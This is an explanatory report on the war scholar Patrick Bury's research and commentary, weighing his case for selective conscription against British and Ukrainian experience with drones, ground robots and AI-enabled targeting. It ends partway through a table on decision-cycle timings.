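# Patrick Bury on AI, autonomy and the future of land warfare

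## Who Patrick Bury is and what he has published

Patrick Bury is an Irish scholar of war and counter-terrorism and a former infantry officer in the British Army. He is Reader in Security, a senior post one step below professor, at the University of Bath in England, and he often explains Russia's war in Ukraine on television and radio. Most of his research on armies is about who joins, what keeps a unit together and what happens when a government tries to reorganise its soldiers. Drones and artificial intelligence (AI) bear on all of this because they may change how many soldiers an army needs and what those soldiers do. But Bury has no known publication devoted to AI in land combat, so readers have to infer his views from his writing on related subjects, some of which is based on years of research and some of which is quick comment on the news.

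### Career

Bury spent five years in the British Army and was a captain in the Royal Irish Regiment. He was in the air assault infantry, who train to enter battle by helicopter or parachute. He served in Sangin, a town in southern Afghanistan where British troops took some of their heaviest losses of the war. According to his University of Bath profile, he later worked as an analyst for NATO and then for a private security firm.

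Bury earned his doctorate at the University of Exeter in 2016 under Anthony King, a scholar of the armed forces with whom he still writes. His thesis, *The Transformation of the Army Reserve*, is about Future Reserves 2020, a plan the British government announced in July 2013. Ministers wanted part-time soldiers who were more capable and easier to deploy. To save money, they also wanted them to take over supply and transport work from full-time soldiers. Bury examined where the plan came from and how it affected the logistics units that had to carry it out.

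He joined the University of Bath in 2017. He has since appeared as an expert witness before the House of Commons Defence Committee and the Polish armed forces' doctrine and training centre. The university says parts of his research on reserve forces were incorporated into British defence policy.

This background prepares Bury better for judging infantry soldiers and the organisations around them than for judging machines. Nothing in it suggests technical work on software or robotics, so when he comments on what a drone can do, he is presumably relying on other people's evidence, as most military analysts do.

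### The basic concepts

An uncrewed system is a vehicle or aircraft with no person aboard. The best-known example is the first-person-view drone, a small and cheap aircraft whose pilot watches the picture from its camera and can fly it straight into a target. Figures from the Australian Army Research Centre give an idea of the scale: seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view drones a year. (The Centre calls this a rise of 900 per cent, but its own numbers differ by a factor of 900.)

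Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task, such as navigating or choosing a target, without a person directing each step. An ordinary first-person-view drone is uncrewed but hardly autonomous, because a pilot steers it by hand. The DroneHunter, an American machine that tracks intruding drones and fires a net at them, can operate entirely on its own using AI, according to its manufacturer. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Irish Defence Forces would use it to guard Casement Aerodrome, near Dublin, when dignitaries flew in for European Union summits. An army can still keep soldiers in charge of an autonomous machine, and the Irish army has operators for the DroneHunter from its Artillery Corps.

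The distinction has practical consequences, and the plan for Casement happens to illustrate one of them. Before launching a DroneHunter, the soldiers will try to jam the intruder's signal and force it to land. Cutting the radio link works against a drone that needs instructions from its pilot. It does much less against one whose own software can navigate and pick out the target. That is one reason why armies are interested in moving from remotely piloted to autonomous systems, a shift that features in RUSI's *The Future of War*, a podcast discussion with the retired American general David Petraeus. (RUSI is the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London.)

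AI-enabled targeting is the use of software to find, identify or rank targets in sensor data. A person may or may not then decide whether to strike. Targeting software does not require an autonomous weapon, because it can pick out a building that a pilot then bombs from an ordinary aircraft. In *Death by Data*, Fitzgerald (2025) quotes an Israeli military analyst on such a system in Gaza. The analyst felt that superiors judged the staff by the number of targets they produced.

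Writers who speak of a transparent battlefield claim that there are now so many sensors that forces can hardly move or gather unseen. Their usual example is Ukraine. *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes cheap, agile surveillance drones as the most marked change that new technology has brought to the fighting there. If the claim is right, the enemy will probably know when a column of tanks gathers in a wood before an attack.

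Better sensors help only if somebody acts on what they detect. The decision cycle is the sequence of detecting something, deciding what to do and acting on it. For example, a drone operator spots a gun, an officer decides it is worth a shell, and a battery fires, ideally before the gun has moved. Soldiers often call this the observe, orient, decide and act loop. Bury and Murphy (2025) also use that phrase in *No Time to Spare*, but they apply it to Irish defence policymaking, which they want to speed up.

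Mass is the number of trained people and weapons that a force can put into a fight and replace as it loses them. The same article gives Ireland as an example of a country that lacks it. In December 2024 Ireland's army, navy and air corps had 7,557 people for 9,739 authorised posts. RUSI's *Delivering 'Mass' for the British Army* deals with the problem on a larger scale. It covers the second echelon, the troops who would follow the first ones into a war, and the poor training of the reserve units that would help to supply them.

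Both countries have an all-volunteer force, made up only of people who chose to join. In an undated conference paper, *The UK: The End of the All Volunteer Force*, Bury describes the British force as short of mass in every service, especially the army. In *The End of the All-Volunteer Force*, Bury (2024) asks Britain to consider supplementing its professional forces with selective conscription, which is compulsory service for a chosen part of an age group.

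Post-Fordism is a term from the sociology of industry. Fordism, named after Henry Ford, is standardised mass production by a large workforce. A post-Fordist organisation keeps a small skilled core, buys much of its other work from outside suppliers, and uses information networks to connect them. Future Reserves 2020 is a military example, because the regular army kept its core and passed logistics work to reservists.

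The Strategic Defence Review is the British government's 2025 review of its defence policy and forces. RUSI's *Afghanistan* summarises its focus as rebuilding Britain's ability to fight a war so that it could deter and defeat Russia. Britain has since heavily emphasised autonomy and uncrewed systems. In RUSI's *Britain hopes drones will help it escape its defence-budget bind* (2026), Matthew Savill, RUSI's director of military sciences, says that unless the government buys and fields the equipment quickly, this is "a bold bet on technological solutions with no margin for error".

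### Research articles

Bath's profile of Bury displays five works, all of them peer-reviewed articles:

- *Above and Beyond the Call of Duty*, on the American Medal of Honor, with Anthony King, 20 November 2025
- *The End of the All-Volunteer Force*, on selective conscription, 1 February 2025 (online since 13 December 2024)
- *Post-Fordism and the Transformation of Transatlantic Counter-Terrorism*, 31 December 2024
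- *How (Not) to Win a Medal*, on gallantry awards and fraud, with Anthony King, 31 October 2024
- *Russian Sabotage in the Gig Economy Era*, with Daniela Richterova and two other colleagues, 17 September 2024

Only the conscription article is directly about the size and shape of land forces, and none of the five is a study of AI. The two articles on medals are about professionalism and how armed forces reward bravery. The remaining two are about counter-terrorism and sabotage.

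These five are a selection, and several older articles deal more directly with armies. Three came out of the reserve research: *Recruitment and Retention in British Army Reserve Logistics Units* (2016), *The Changing Nature of Reserve Cohesion* (2017) and the co-written *Future Reserves 2020, the British Army and the politics of military innovation* (2019). Work like this can show what happens when a government orders an army to change. In the cohesion article, Bury found that the plan was gradually changing the habits of reserve units, but that the realities of part-time service kept limiting its effect. This suggests that a plan to rebuild an army around drones would run into problems of its own, though research on reservists cannot show whether the drones would work.

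Bury's *US Special Forces transformation* (2022) is the article that comes nearest to future war, though it is mainly about how an American special operations headquarters reorganised itself to fight Al-Qaeda in Iraq. Bury used new interviews and documents to dispute an earlier scholar's account of that change, and he drew a wider conclusion about how far armies can come to work as networks. The article went online on 14 February 2022, ten days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it does not draw on the drone war that followed.

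### Books and think-tank work

Bury has written two books. *Callsign Hades* (2010) is a memoir of his platoon's tour in Sangin. It is good evidence of what close combat requires of a small group of soldiers, and it gives some weight to what he later wrote about cohesion. But it is one officer's account of fighting insurgents, years before cheap attack drones became common over front lines, so it is not a guide to fighting under them.

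*Mission Improbable* (2019) is based on Bury's doctoral research. In the University of Bath's *New book on the transformation of the British Army Reserve*, he says the two main lessons are how far politics and ideology drove the reform and "how difficult reserve transformation is in general". He judged that some units would struggle to deliver what the plan required, but that the integration of reservists with regular soldiers was going better.

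His think-tank work is mostly about intelligence services. He is a researcher on the Intelligence Reform Initiative of GLOBSEC, a think tank based in Bratislava. With Michael Chertoff, a former United States Secretary of Homeland Security, he wrote *New Intelligence Strategies for a New Decade* (2020) for the RUSI Journal, which is published by another think tank. This work shows what Bury wants governments to do and how he sees the threats they face, but it is advocacy, and an author arguing for a reform has less reason to dwell on the evidence against it. The conscription article partly belongs in this group because, although it was peer reviewed, it also appeared in the RUSI Journal and Bury aimed it at the coming defence review.

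### Journalism and broadcasting

Bury has appeared on the BBC, Sky News, Al Jazeera and many other channels, and on every series of National Geographic's *Nazi Megastructures*. He has written regularly for The Irish Times, The Guardian and The Independent, and Arab News lists him as a columnist. The pieces that bear on armies or on the war in Ukraine include:

- *War is changing. We must adapt and learn the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan*, on the British political site Left Foot Forward, undated but earlier than the defence review of 2010
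- *Reforming the Army Reserve: A Response*, with Alex Neads, on the military site Wavell Room, 7 November 2019
- *Reflections on Ukraine War: One Year On*, a University of Bath page to which he contributed a section, 22 February 2023
- *No Time to Hide: The Future of Irish Defense and Security*, with the historian David Murphy, on the American site War on the Rocks, 3 March 2023
- *Ukraine war: Kursk offensive has taken the war into Russia...*, 14 August 2024
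- *No Time to Spare: Irish Defense and Security in 2025*, also with Murphy and also on War on the Rocks, 17 March 2025

The Left Foot Forward piece carries only a name, but the subject and the period make it very likely that this is the same Patrick Bury. Drones get one sentence in it. The two War on the Rocks articles deal with Irish pay, recruitment, ships and radar. One includes a story that can only be Bury's: after Afghanistan he tried to transfer to the Irish Army as a British captain, and was told that he would need to involve the minister. No column or article by him about AI in land combat has come to light in any of these outlets. (Neads, by contrast, went on to publish a journal article on AI and the Australian Army in 2023.)

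Bury's news commentary has an advantage over his scholarly work because anyone can check whether it was wrong. In February 2023 he thought Ukraine had "a decent chance of punching through Russian lines" if it used its forces well, but that summer's offensive failed to do so. Commentary written this quickly records what an informed observer noticed at the time, but it seldom includes enough evidence to support a general claim about how wars will go.

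### Why AI is missing

Bury's current job probably explains much of the gap. He holds a Future Leaders Fellowship from UK Research and Innovation, the British government's research funder, for a project on how counter-terrorism in Europe and North America changed between 2001 and 2025. The project includes a programme to build trust among counter-terrorism officials. He also belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. His listed research interests include information technology only for its effect on terrorism, and they do not include uncrewed systems.

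Bury has still done some work on armies with funding from the same fellowship scheme. He acknowledges that funding in the 2022 article on American special forces and the article on conscription, the two scholarly works in which he says most about what armies will need next.

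## His scholarly argument: armies still need large numbers of people

Bury argues for a larger army in *The End of the All-Volunteer Force*, which appeared six months before the Strategic Defence Review. He thinks Britain has too few soldiers and that a small, carefully chosen intake of conscripts would help make up the numbers. The government has since put over £5bn into uncrewed systems and ruled out conscription for now. The strength of his argument depends largely on how much of a soldier's work those machines can take over.

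### The case for selective conscription

Bury argues that social, cultural and economic change has left young Britons with less understanding of the armed forces, less support for them and less motivation to join. Meanwhile, the threats to Britain are growing, and the forces lack the mass to meet them. After examining what has worked in other countries, he recommends that Britain consider compulsory service, but only on a "highly selective" basis.

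He calls the result a hybrid force, in which conscripts serve alongside professionals and add to both the regulars and the reserves. He also expects it to teach young people what the armed forces do and to make society more resilient. The yearly selection would give the state the data and systems to expand conscription quickly if it had to. That may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because a government that has never registered or tested its young adults would lose months learning how to do it after a war had started.

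The article's abstract contains nothing about drones or AI. It presents the shortage as a matter of numbers, willingness and threat.

Norway shows how selective service can work. According to an article in The Spectator Australia, the system came about almost by accident. When Norway shrank its forces in the 1990s and 2000s, it needed fewer conscripts, so it could pick the best young men instead of training all of them. In 2016 it extended service to women, which gave it more candidates to choose from. Young Norwegians now compete for places because service looks so good on a CV. Sweden has copied the model.

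Elsewhere the reasons for conscription vary. Carnegie India (2024) lists nine European states that never suspended it. Some kept it because they felt close to a regional conflict and could not count on NATO's protection. Denmark kept it as an educational and civic tool even while the threat was receding. Denmark and Norway are now taking more conscripts. *Universal, selective, and lottery-based*, from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, describes their older systems as a way to recruit for small professional forces. So the selective model has a longer record of finding good recruits than of raising large forces, and Bury wants it to do both.

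He uses policy analysis and compares countries. Such comparisons can show that a democracy is able to run such a scheme and that young people will tolerate it, but not how the conscripts would fight, since neither Norway nor Sweden has sent them into a war like Ukraine's. A search for best practice also tends to select the countries where things went well.

### The shortage of volunteers

According to RUSI's page for Bury's article, the British forces lost experienced people in 2023 at a rate almost 60 per cent higher than they recruited replacements. The balance has since improved. The House of Lords Library (2026) reports that 14,340 people joined the regular forces in 2025 and 13,500 left. In the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), ministers credit better pay and housing and report that the army took in 980 more people than it lost in the year to March 2026.

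The number of full-time trained soldiers in the army has been slower to recover. It fell by nearly 7 per cent, from 75,710 in January 2023 to 70,630 in January 2026. Some of the new recruits are presumably still in training.

Bury's claim about young people concerns a much slower change, so one better year does not refute it. But that year does weaken the argument from his claim to conscription, because money and housing seem to solve part of the problem. His claim about mass is better supported, since the army would still be small even if it filled every post.

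Polling supports him on motivation. In early 2024 a third of Britons aged 18 to 40 said they would refuse to serve in a world war even if Britain faced imminent invasion, more than said they would volunteer or accept being called up, according to YouGov's *Why won't Britons serve in the armed forces if called*. But the finding is also a problem for his remedy, because people who will not volunteer may not obey a call-up either. A highly selective scheme could probably avoid this by choosing from those who are willing, although it would then be much like inviting people to volunteer.

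### Objections to conscription

The army may not want conscripts. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, proposed national service, The Spectator Australia's *Sunak's national service may end up backfiring* (2024) asked how the forces would cope with a yearly intake of about a tenth of their strength. Britain ended its earlier national service partly because the army was tired of training people who soon left. Taking conscripts selectively, as Bury suggests, would reduce this burden, but a small intake adds few soldiers each year. The numbers build up only if those who leave stay on in a reserve that keeps them trained.

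Carnegie India points out that service also delays conscripts' professional education and the skills they would bring to the labour market. A selective scheme puts this burden on fewer people, but they may ask why the state picked them. Norway addresses this by making a place worth having, but Britain would have to build that prestige from nothing.

RUSI's *Conscription in the UK*, published before Bury's article, accepts that Britain may need larger ground forces but disputes that the state and society need to mobilise for them. It argues that much of the West's success in the Cold War came from avoiding the exhaustion that mobilisation brings, and that in Korea and Vietnam mobilisation often eroded public support. This is a strong argument against calling up a whole generation, but it has less force against Bury's proposal, which would leave most young people alone unless a major war came.

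Ed Arnold of RUSI raises a more practical difficulty in BBC News' *How long Britain could really fight for if war broke out tomorrow* (2025). Sweden, Germany and France still have an institutional memory of military service, but Britain has had none since the 1960s, and attempts to start a national conversation about service have mostly backfired. Bury could reply that this is a reason to begin with a small scheme, but it is also a reason to doubt that a Scandinavian model would transfer easily.

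A count of Finland's active personnel leaves out most of the reserve it builds through conscription. This weakens an objection in an E-International Relations article, which calls comparison with conscript countries futile, partly because Britain has 153,200 active personnel and Finland only 19,250.

The main voluntary alternative is a bigger part-time reserve. RUSI's *Without a Strong Volunteer Reserve, the UK Military Cannot Hope to Compete* estimates that a reserve sub-unit costs about 20 per cent as much as a regular one until the army mobilises it, and roughly the same as a regular one afterwards. Britain relied on part-time soldiers in 1914, when it had 14 divisions of Territorials behind its six regular divisions. It deployed six of the 14 between October 1914 and April 1915. Bury's research on Future Reserves 2020 is a reason for caution, since he found that the realities of part-time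 service limited what reserve units could become.

### Whether machines can supply mass

Lord Robertson, Fiona Hill and General Sir Richard Barrons, who wrote the Strategic Defence Review, put less weight on headcount than Bury does. In passages that the House of Lords Library quotes, they call simple counts of people and platforms "outdated and inadequate", because lethality now comes from networks of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems. They wanted an army ten times more lethal, but they saw no scope for cutting the number of trained regulars and wrote that the army needed more mass. They differ from Bury mainly over where that mass should come from.

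Money explains part of the difference. Britain probably cannot afford both many more full-time soldiers and better firepower and readiness, according to RUSI's article on the army's second echelon. Planners therefore talk about getting a greater effect from the force they already have.

A guest commentary published by RUSI describes how uncrewed systems might do this. At present, a pilot usually flies one drone. With "one-to-many" control, a single operator would supervise a group of them. One drone could find a target, another confirm it, a third strike it, and a fourth jam the enemy or act as a decoy. A few operators could do this from protected, dispersed positions, with fewer radio signals to reveal their location. If it works, a small team could fly as many drones as a large one does today.

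Jack Watling and Robert Tollast of RUSI were much less hopeful in a report of November 2026, based on interviews with Ukrainian commanders and data from the war. Forces News' *Drones are unlikely to reduce the need for military personnel* quotes Tollast as saying that a successful drone pilot relies on radio specialists who know the antennas, people who understand concealment, and others who dig the positions. Watling and Tollast also asked how a British light infantry battalion of 561 people could take on drone reconnaissance, strike, interception and resupply. Unless the battalion grows, every soldier who moves to one of those tasks leaves another job undone.

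Both accounts could be right. Suppose a hypothetical drone team has eight members, one of whom is the pilot. If software lets the pilot control four drones instead of one, the army gets more firepower per soldier, but the team still needs eight people. To need fewer people, the army would also have to automate the digging, repairs and carrying, which would depend more on ground robots than on better flying software.

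How far could greater firepower make up for small numbers? Matthew Savill of RUSI has asked what a tenfold increase in lethality even means. A simple model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War gives one possible answer. In a fight where each side can aim at the other's soldiers, Lanchester measured a force's strength as

strength = lethality × numbers²

Numbers count twice because a bigger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets. Making an army ten times more lethal is therefore worth only about 3.2 times the numbers (the square root of ten). Such an army of 76,000 would match an old-style army of about 240,000, not 760,000. Real battles seldom fit the equation closely, but it shows why lethality must rise so much to make up for having fewer people. The advantage disappears if the enemy also becomes ten times more lethal, and Russia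 is buying drones too.

Russia is also finding people to operate its drones. The Institute for the Study of War in Washington put Russia's dedicated Unmanned Systems Forces at about 87,000 personnel in early 2026, according to *ISW*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news. That is almost a quarter more than the British Army's full-time trained strength, which was 70,630 that January. Russia is a bigger country fighting a full-scale war, and the figure includes people far from the front, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that drones let an army do without people.

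Watling has said that drones will not replace soldiers, in Forces News' *Drones alone not the future and will not replace soldiers on battlefield*. Justin Bronk, his colleague at RUSI, warns Western forces against relying on drones as heavily as Ukraine does, in Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles*. Because they work at the same institute, their views should not count as independent findings. But the evidence so far favours Bury on the narrower question of whether drones will fill the army's empty posts.

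### What Britain decided

The government chose to have slightly more soldiers and many more machines. The reviewers had asked for a small increase in army regulars as a priority. In the Ministry of Defence's investment plan of 30 June 2026, ministers set a target of 76,000, to be reached between 2030 and 2035. If they count it in the same way as today's trained strength, the army would be almost exactly the size it was in January 2023. They also wrote that Ukraine had reinforced "the necessity for mass".

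The reviewers also wanted 20 per cent more active reservists when funding allowed. According to the House of Lords Library, 4,060 people joined the volunteer reserves in 2025 and 4,010 left, a net gain of 50. Increasing the trained reserve by a fifth would mean adding about 5,800 people, which would take more than a century at that rate. The increase therefore depends on the government finding the money and changing what it offers reservists.

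Tusa (2025) reported in *How Gen Z could be nudged into conscription* that the review proposed military gap years for school leavers. *UK Conscription Talk Intensifies as Experts List Who Would Be Called Up*, on the aggregator Particle.news, reports that the first pilot has 150 places for people under 25, starting in March 2026, and that the ministry has no plans for conscription. The pilot fits Bury's aim of introducing young people to the forces, but it is far too small to add mass, and because it is voluntary it cannot test a system for calling people up.

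On uncrewed systems the plan allots over £5bn across all three services over four years. John Healey, as defence secretary, had earlier promised £4bn, according to UKPOL's *Defence Secretary Unveils Sweeping Army Reforms and £4 Billion Drone Investment*. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), by a group that campaigns against armed drones, counts over £5bn more for military AI. The army's share of the plan looks like this:

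| Army programme | What it buys | Planned spending, 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxer | Wheeled armoured vehicles | £2.2bn |
| Ajax | Armoured fighting vehicles | £1.1bn |
| Challenger 3 | Tanks | £1.1bn |
| Project CORVUS | Long-range surveillance, including new drones | £450m |
| Land Lethality Pipeline | Cheap, expendable autonomous systems and weapons | £400m |
| Project ASGARD | A network for AI-enabled targeting | £370m |
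| Project NYX | Armed drones to fly with Apache helicopters | £220m |
| Uncrewed ground vehicles | Robots to carry loads and support close combat | £150m |

The three crewed vehicles receive £4.4bn and the other five programmes about £1.6bn. Ministers describe the crewed equipment as essential for seizing and defending ground, so the plan puts less emphasis on robots than the speeches that went with it.

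The plan does not buy drones on anything like a Ukrainian scale either. Ukraine uses roughly 200,000 a month, according to the UK government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen armed forces*, or 9.6 million over the plan's four years at that rate. Divided among that many drones, the £400m for expendable systems and weapons comes to about £42 each. Britain is not at war, and it would be foolish to stockpile drones that will soon be out of date. The promised mass of machines, like Bury's mass of conscripts, therefore depends mostly on an ability to expand quickly when a war begins.

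The politics are also unsettled. Healey resigned before the plan came out, and Drone Wars UK notes that by September Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and a new defence secretary, Wes Streeting. When the plan appeared, ministers had not yet explained where £4.7bn of its £15bn in extra money would come from.

### Post-Fordism and an army that uses AI

Bury also uses post-Fordism to explain how armies reorganise. The theory describes organisations with a small core, outside suppliers and information networks, and he has applied it to Western military logistics and, in his 2024 article, to counter-terrorism. Any prediction from it about an army adopting AI is an inference.

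The core would probably become more technical, with more software and radio specialists for each rifleman. Private companies would move closer to the fighting, because the enemy would keep learning to defeat their software and the people who wrote it would need to update it constantly. Units would also depend more on the network, so losing it would do more damage.

British plans are already moving in this direction. The reviewers wanted the ministry to sign contracts for new commercial technology within three months and to spend at least 10 per cent of its equipment budget on novel technologies. The £1.8bn Digital Targeting Web, the sort of network the theory describes, will use AI to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the services.

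The reviewers expect complex systems to become easier to operate with less training, so they advise the navy to use more reservists and free its regulars for the front line. If AI did the same for the army, conscripts would become useful sooner, and there would be less reason to complain about training people only to lose them. Tollast's evidence suggests the opposite. He says that knowledge of electronic warfare still needs to spread widely through the force, and that the army lacks places to practise it on a large scale.

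The theory also suggests why an efficient army may be fragile. A post-Fordist company can manage with few spare workers because it can hire more. An army that loses its trained drone crews in the first months of a war cannot hire replacements with the same skills, and its civilian suppliers may refuse to go where the crews went. Bury's hybrid force keeps the small professional core rather than returning to the mass armies of the twentieth century, but puts more people behind that core, some of them conscripts, to replace those it loses.

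## His commentary on Ukraine, and what drones and AI have done there

Bury's fullest known comment on the fighting in Ukraine is an article about Ukraine's surprise attack into the Russian region of Kursk in August 2024. Drones are important in his account, but he does not mention AI. He has no known comment on autonomous weapons, AI-enabled targeting or ground robots either, so evidence on those subjects has to come from other people. His account of Kursk is still worth reading closely because many writers think drones have made such an attack almost impossible.

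### The Kursk article

The Conversation, a site where academics comment on the news, published the article on 14 August 2024, eight days after the attack began. By then Ukraine had advanced up to 30 kilometres and taken about 800 square kilometres. In the article, one reprint of which is titled *Putting Putin on the back foot*, Bury (2024) admits that the attack surprised him too. People who followed the war closely had not thought Ukraine could spare the soldiers and equipment.

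He gives several reasons for the success. The Ukrainians kept their plans secret, unlike in 2023, when leaked American documents revealed which units would take part in their summer offensive. "Perhaps most importantly", in his view, they chose a weakly defended piece of border near the town of Sudzha, nearly 200 kilometres from the closest part of the front. They also protected the advancing troops with a "bubble" of air defence and electronic warfare. The air defences kept Russian jets and helicopters away, and the jamming cut the radio links that Russian surveillance drones needed.

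Bury discusses surprise under constant surveillance, although he does not use the phrase "transparent battlefield". He writes that on the main front, Russia watched continuously with drones and paired them with guided missiles and bombs, which made it very hard for Ukrainian forces to move or gather. He explains Kursk by saying that Ukraine attacked where the Russians were not watching and striking in this way, and then prevented them from doing so there.

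He also noticed Ukrainian crews using first-person-view drones against helicopters, which he believed was a first. He thought the tactic could have a major effect, because Russian attack helicopters had done much to break up the 2023 offensive. Still, the drones were one part of an operation that also used tanks, reconnaissance groups, jets and elements of six brigades.

Bury expected Russia's larger numbers to prevail eventually, and advised that if Ukraine meant to withdraw, it should do so sooner rather than later. His forecast was right. Ukraine held on for about seven months, but Russian forces retook Sudzha in March 2025 and nearly all the remaining ground that spring. He had also suggested that Ukraine might trade the land in negotiations, but it lost the land before it could do so.

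### What he has written about detection and response

Seven months after the Kursk article, Bury and Murphy imagined a crisis in Ireland in February 2029. A new Irish radar detects a cargo plane from Moscow that has switched off its transponder and turned towards Shannon Airport. Ireland has no fighter jets to send, so its special forces set off by road, and the radar makes almost no difference even though it works.

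Bury's reports for GLOBSEC include a real case of the same kind. Bury and Richterova (2016), in *Globsec Intelligence Reform Initiative*, examined how European and American counter-terrorism agencies could work together better. In the text GLOBSEC (2017) published, they describe the brothers who attacked the French magazine Charlie Hebdo in January 2015. The United States had told France about the brothers' activities in Yemen. French agencies began watching them but stopped in spring 2014, probably for lack of resources. The report calls this a failure to direct effort and set priorities.

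Bury, Richterova and colleagues (2018) do not discuss AI in war. The closest they come is a proposal for a search tool that would tell one country whether another held information on a suspect, while each kept control of its own data. They also mention a French law that allowed automated searches for suspicious patterns of communication, and a call by European leaders for technology companies to detect terrorist material automatically. They report these as policy developments and do not assess how well the software works.

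Bury keeps returning to cases in which somebody had information but did not, or could not, act on it. It would be a stretch to base a theory of AI on these cases, which involve a radar, two terrorists and a search tool. But a reader may reasonably infer that he would ask who will respond to what any new sensor or targeting program finds.

### Surprise on a transparent battlefield

Dense surveillance punishes large groups more than small ones, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that drones have a 5 per cent chance of spotting each vehicle that moves towards the front on a given night, and that each vehicle's luck is independent of the others'. The chance that they miss all of *n* vehicles is

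0.95ⁿ

The chance that every vehicle goes undetected is 95 per cent for one vehicle, about 36 per cent for 20 and less than 5 per cent for 60. In practice the odds are worse, because an operator who finds one vehicle will look for more nearby. Armies respond by spreading out, but to break through a defended line they must bring people and vehicles together again, which is when the enemy's drones and artillery do the most damage.

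The University of Oxford's *War of the Drones* compares the result to the Western Front in the First World War. Thousands of opposing drones now make it deadly to cross open ground, much as machine guns did then. Soldiers have adapted by becoming very hard to find. In *Ukraine's drone force grows from European foxhole to global defences*, McElroy (2026) reports that a drone company's chief executive described troops scattered in one-person foxholes.

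Kursk shows that an army can be seen and still achieve surprise, because the enemy still has to work out why it is there. Elements of six brigades presumably had hundreds of vehicles, so on the arithmetic above the Russians would almost certainly have noticed some of them, and apparently they did. Bury mentions reports that Russian border troops tried to warn of the build-up. According to The Spectator Australia, Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's armed forces, reportedly had intelligence warnings two weeks beforehand and dismissed them as implausible. An opinion article in the Deccan Herald says Ukraine made its preparations look like defensive reinforcement.

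This is good evidence against the strongest form of the transparency claim, that surprise is no longer possible. It is much weaker evidence that Ukraine or anyone else could do the same on a busy front. Bury attributes the success largely to the sector being quiet, and Russia has had good reason to watch its border more carefully since.

Part of his explanation is also out of date. The jamming he considered crucial works against radio-controlled drones, but pilots now also control drones through a hair-thin glass fibre that unwinds behind them in flight. Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers reports that these drones first appeared in 2024, that both armies use them widely and that jammers cannot stop them. An army repeating the Kursk attack today would need to shoot these drones down, catch them in nets or find their pilots.

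The drones also reach further. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian forces have adapted first-person-view drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, to strike the areas just behind Ukraine's front. It thinks this probably helped several Russian advances. Neither side had managed such attacks before, because air defences and jamming were too dense. Troops and supplies for an offensive therefore have to gather further back and travel further under threat.

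Bad weather and camouflage can still help soldiers avoid detection by drones. Fog and heavy rain obscure cameras' view, and strong wind grounds small drones, but an army cannot rely on bad weather when it attacks. At night, drones use infrared cameras to detect body heat. Euromaidan Press reports that Western thermal blankets cost $2,000 each, so Ukraine has begun making its own camouflage. A blanket may save an infantryman in a trench but does little to hide a column of tanks with hot engines.

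### How far drones guide themselves

RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, published in November 2026, contains the most useful recent evidence on autonomy. Its author, Noah Sylvia, draws on visits to Ukraine and conversations there. Sylvia found that AI mostly does narrow jobs, such as onboard software that recognises and tracks objects in a drone's video or helps the drone navigate without a satellite signal. When a drone locks on to a vehicle and finishes the attack without its radio link, the pilot has usually already chosen the target, so only the last part of the flight is autonomous.

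Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian gun turret for shooting down drones, can in theory engage targets on its own. But technicians and users told Sylvia that crews rarely if ever use that mode, because there is too little good data to train the software and Russia keeps changing its long-range drones. People steer the turrets remotely instead.

BFBS's *Ukrainian drones learn from 4 years of war* (2026) reports that Ukraine has more drone video than anyone could watch in 200 years and is using it to train software. Mukhina's *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (2026) reports that up to 12 British companies may train AI on Ukrainian battlefield images, which must stay inside Ukraine's protected system. These reports are compatible with what the turret crews said, because millions of pictures of tanks will help software recognise tanks but will not help much with a new type of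 drone that has flown over Ukraine only a few times.

It is hard to say how long this will remain true. AI has improved very quickly in 2026, and time and money often solve problems like a shortage of training data. But RUSI's Sylvia expects manual control of the turrets to last for some time, because training software against such a changeable enemy is expensive and complicated.

### What ground robots do

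Ground robots have moved from experiments to regular use in about two years. The Dispatch describes an early landmark in December 2024, when Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that machines were increasingly holding the Ukrainian front line by early 2026.

Many of them carry supplies forward and bring wounded soldiers back, which is duller work but probably saves more lives. A June 2026 Defense One article, found in Slashdot's *Thanks To Robots, Ukraine Is Now Talking About Winning, Not Just Surviving*, reports that people fully control some of these vehicles. So a robot may take a driver out of danger without reducing the number of drivers.

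Ukrainian units also invent quickly. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's soldiers cracked problem US chased for 30 years*, describes a flying drone that drops a small combat robot, the Desantnyk, behind Russian lines. Soldiers used it in combat 10 days after coming up with the idea. That speed is impressive, but one successful mission is not enough to judge how many robots get stuck, lose their signal or run out of power before they achieve anything.

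Mud and craters stop ground robots, and hills and buildings block their radio links much more than they block a drone's. The robots are also slow, and enemy drones can see them. A robot with a machine gun may well stop Russian infantry from crossing a field, and so hold ground, but it still takes people to clear a cellar, deal with prisoners or repair a broken robot. Burke (2026) makes the same point in the subtitle of *August in Ukraine*, "Despite Drones and Robot Dogs, People Still Matter".

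Bury's case for conscripts would weaken if robots took over most of an army's carrying and digging, but the evidence so far does not show them doing that.

### Asgard, the Digital Targeting Web and the slowest step

Britain hopes to shorten the decision cycle with the army's Project Asgard and the wider Digital Targeting Web. Ukraine's nearest equivalent to the Web is DELTA, which began as a shared map of the battlefield and now also helps with targeting and planning. RUSI's Sylvia thinks Ukraine has gained more from connecting its systems in this way than from AI. Sylvia's lesson for the Web is that Britain needs flexible ways of combining data and someone with enough authority to make everyone use them.

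Faster software helps only with the steps it speeds up. In a hypothetical case, a drone films an enemy gun that will drive away 18 minutes later.

| Step | Now | Faster recognition | Faster approval and supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the gun in the video | 5 min | 0.5 min | 5 min |
| Send the report to headquarters | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| Approve the strike | 10 min | 10 min | 5 min |
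| Find a battery with ammunition | 7 min | 7 min | 3.5 min |
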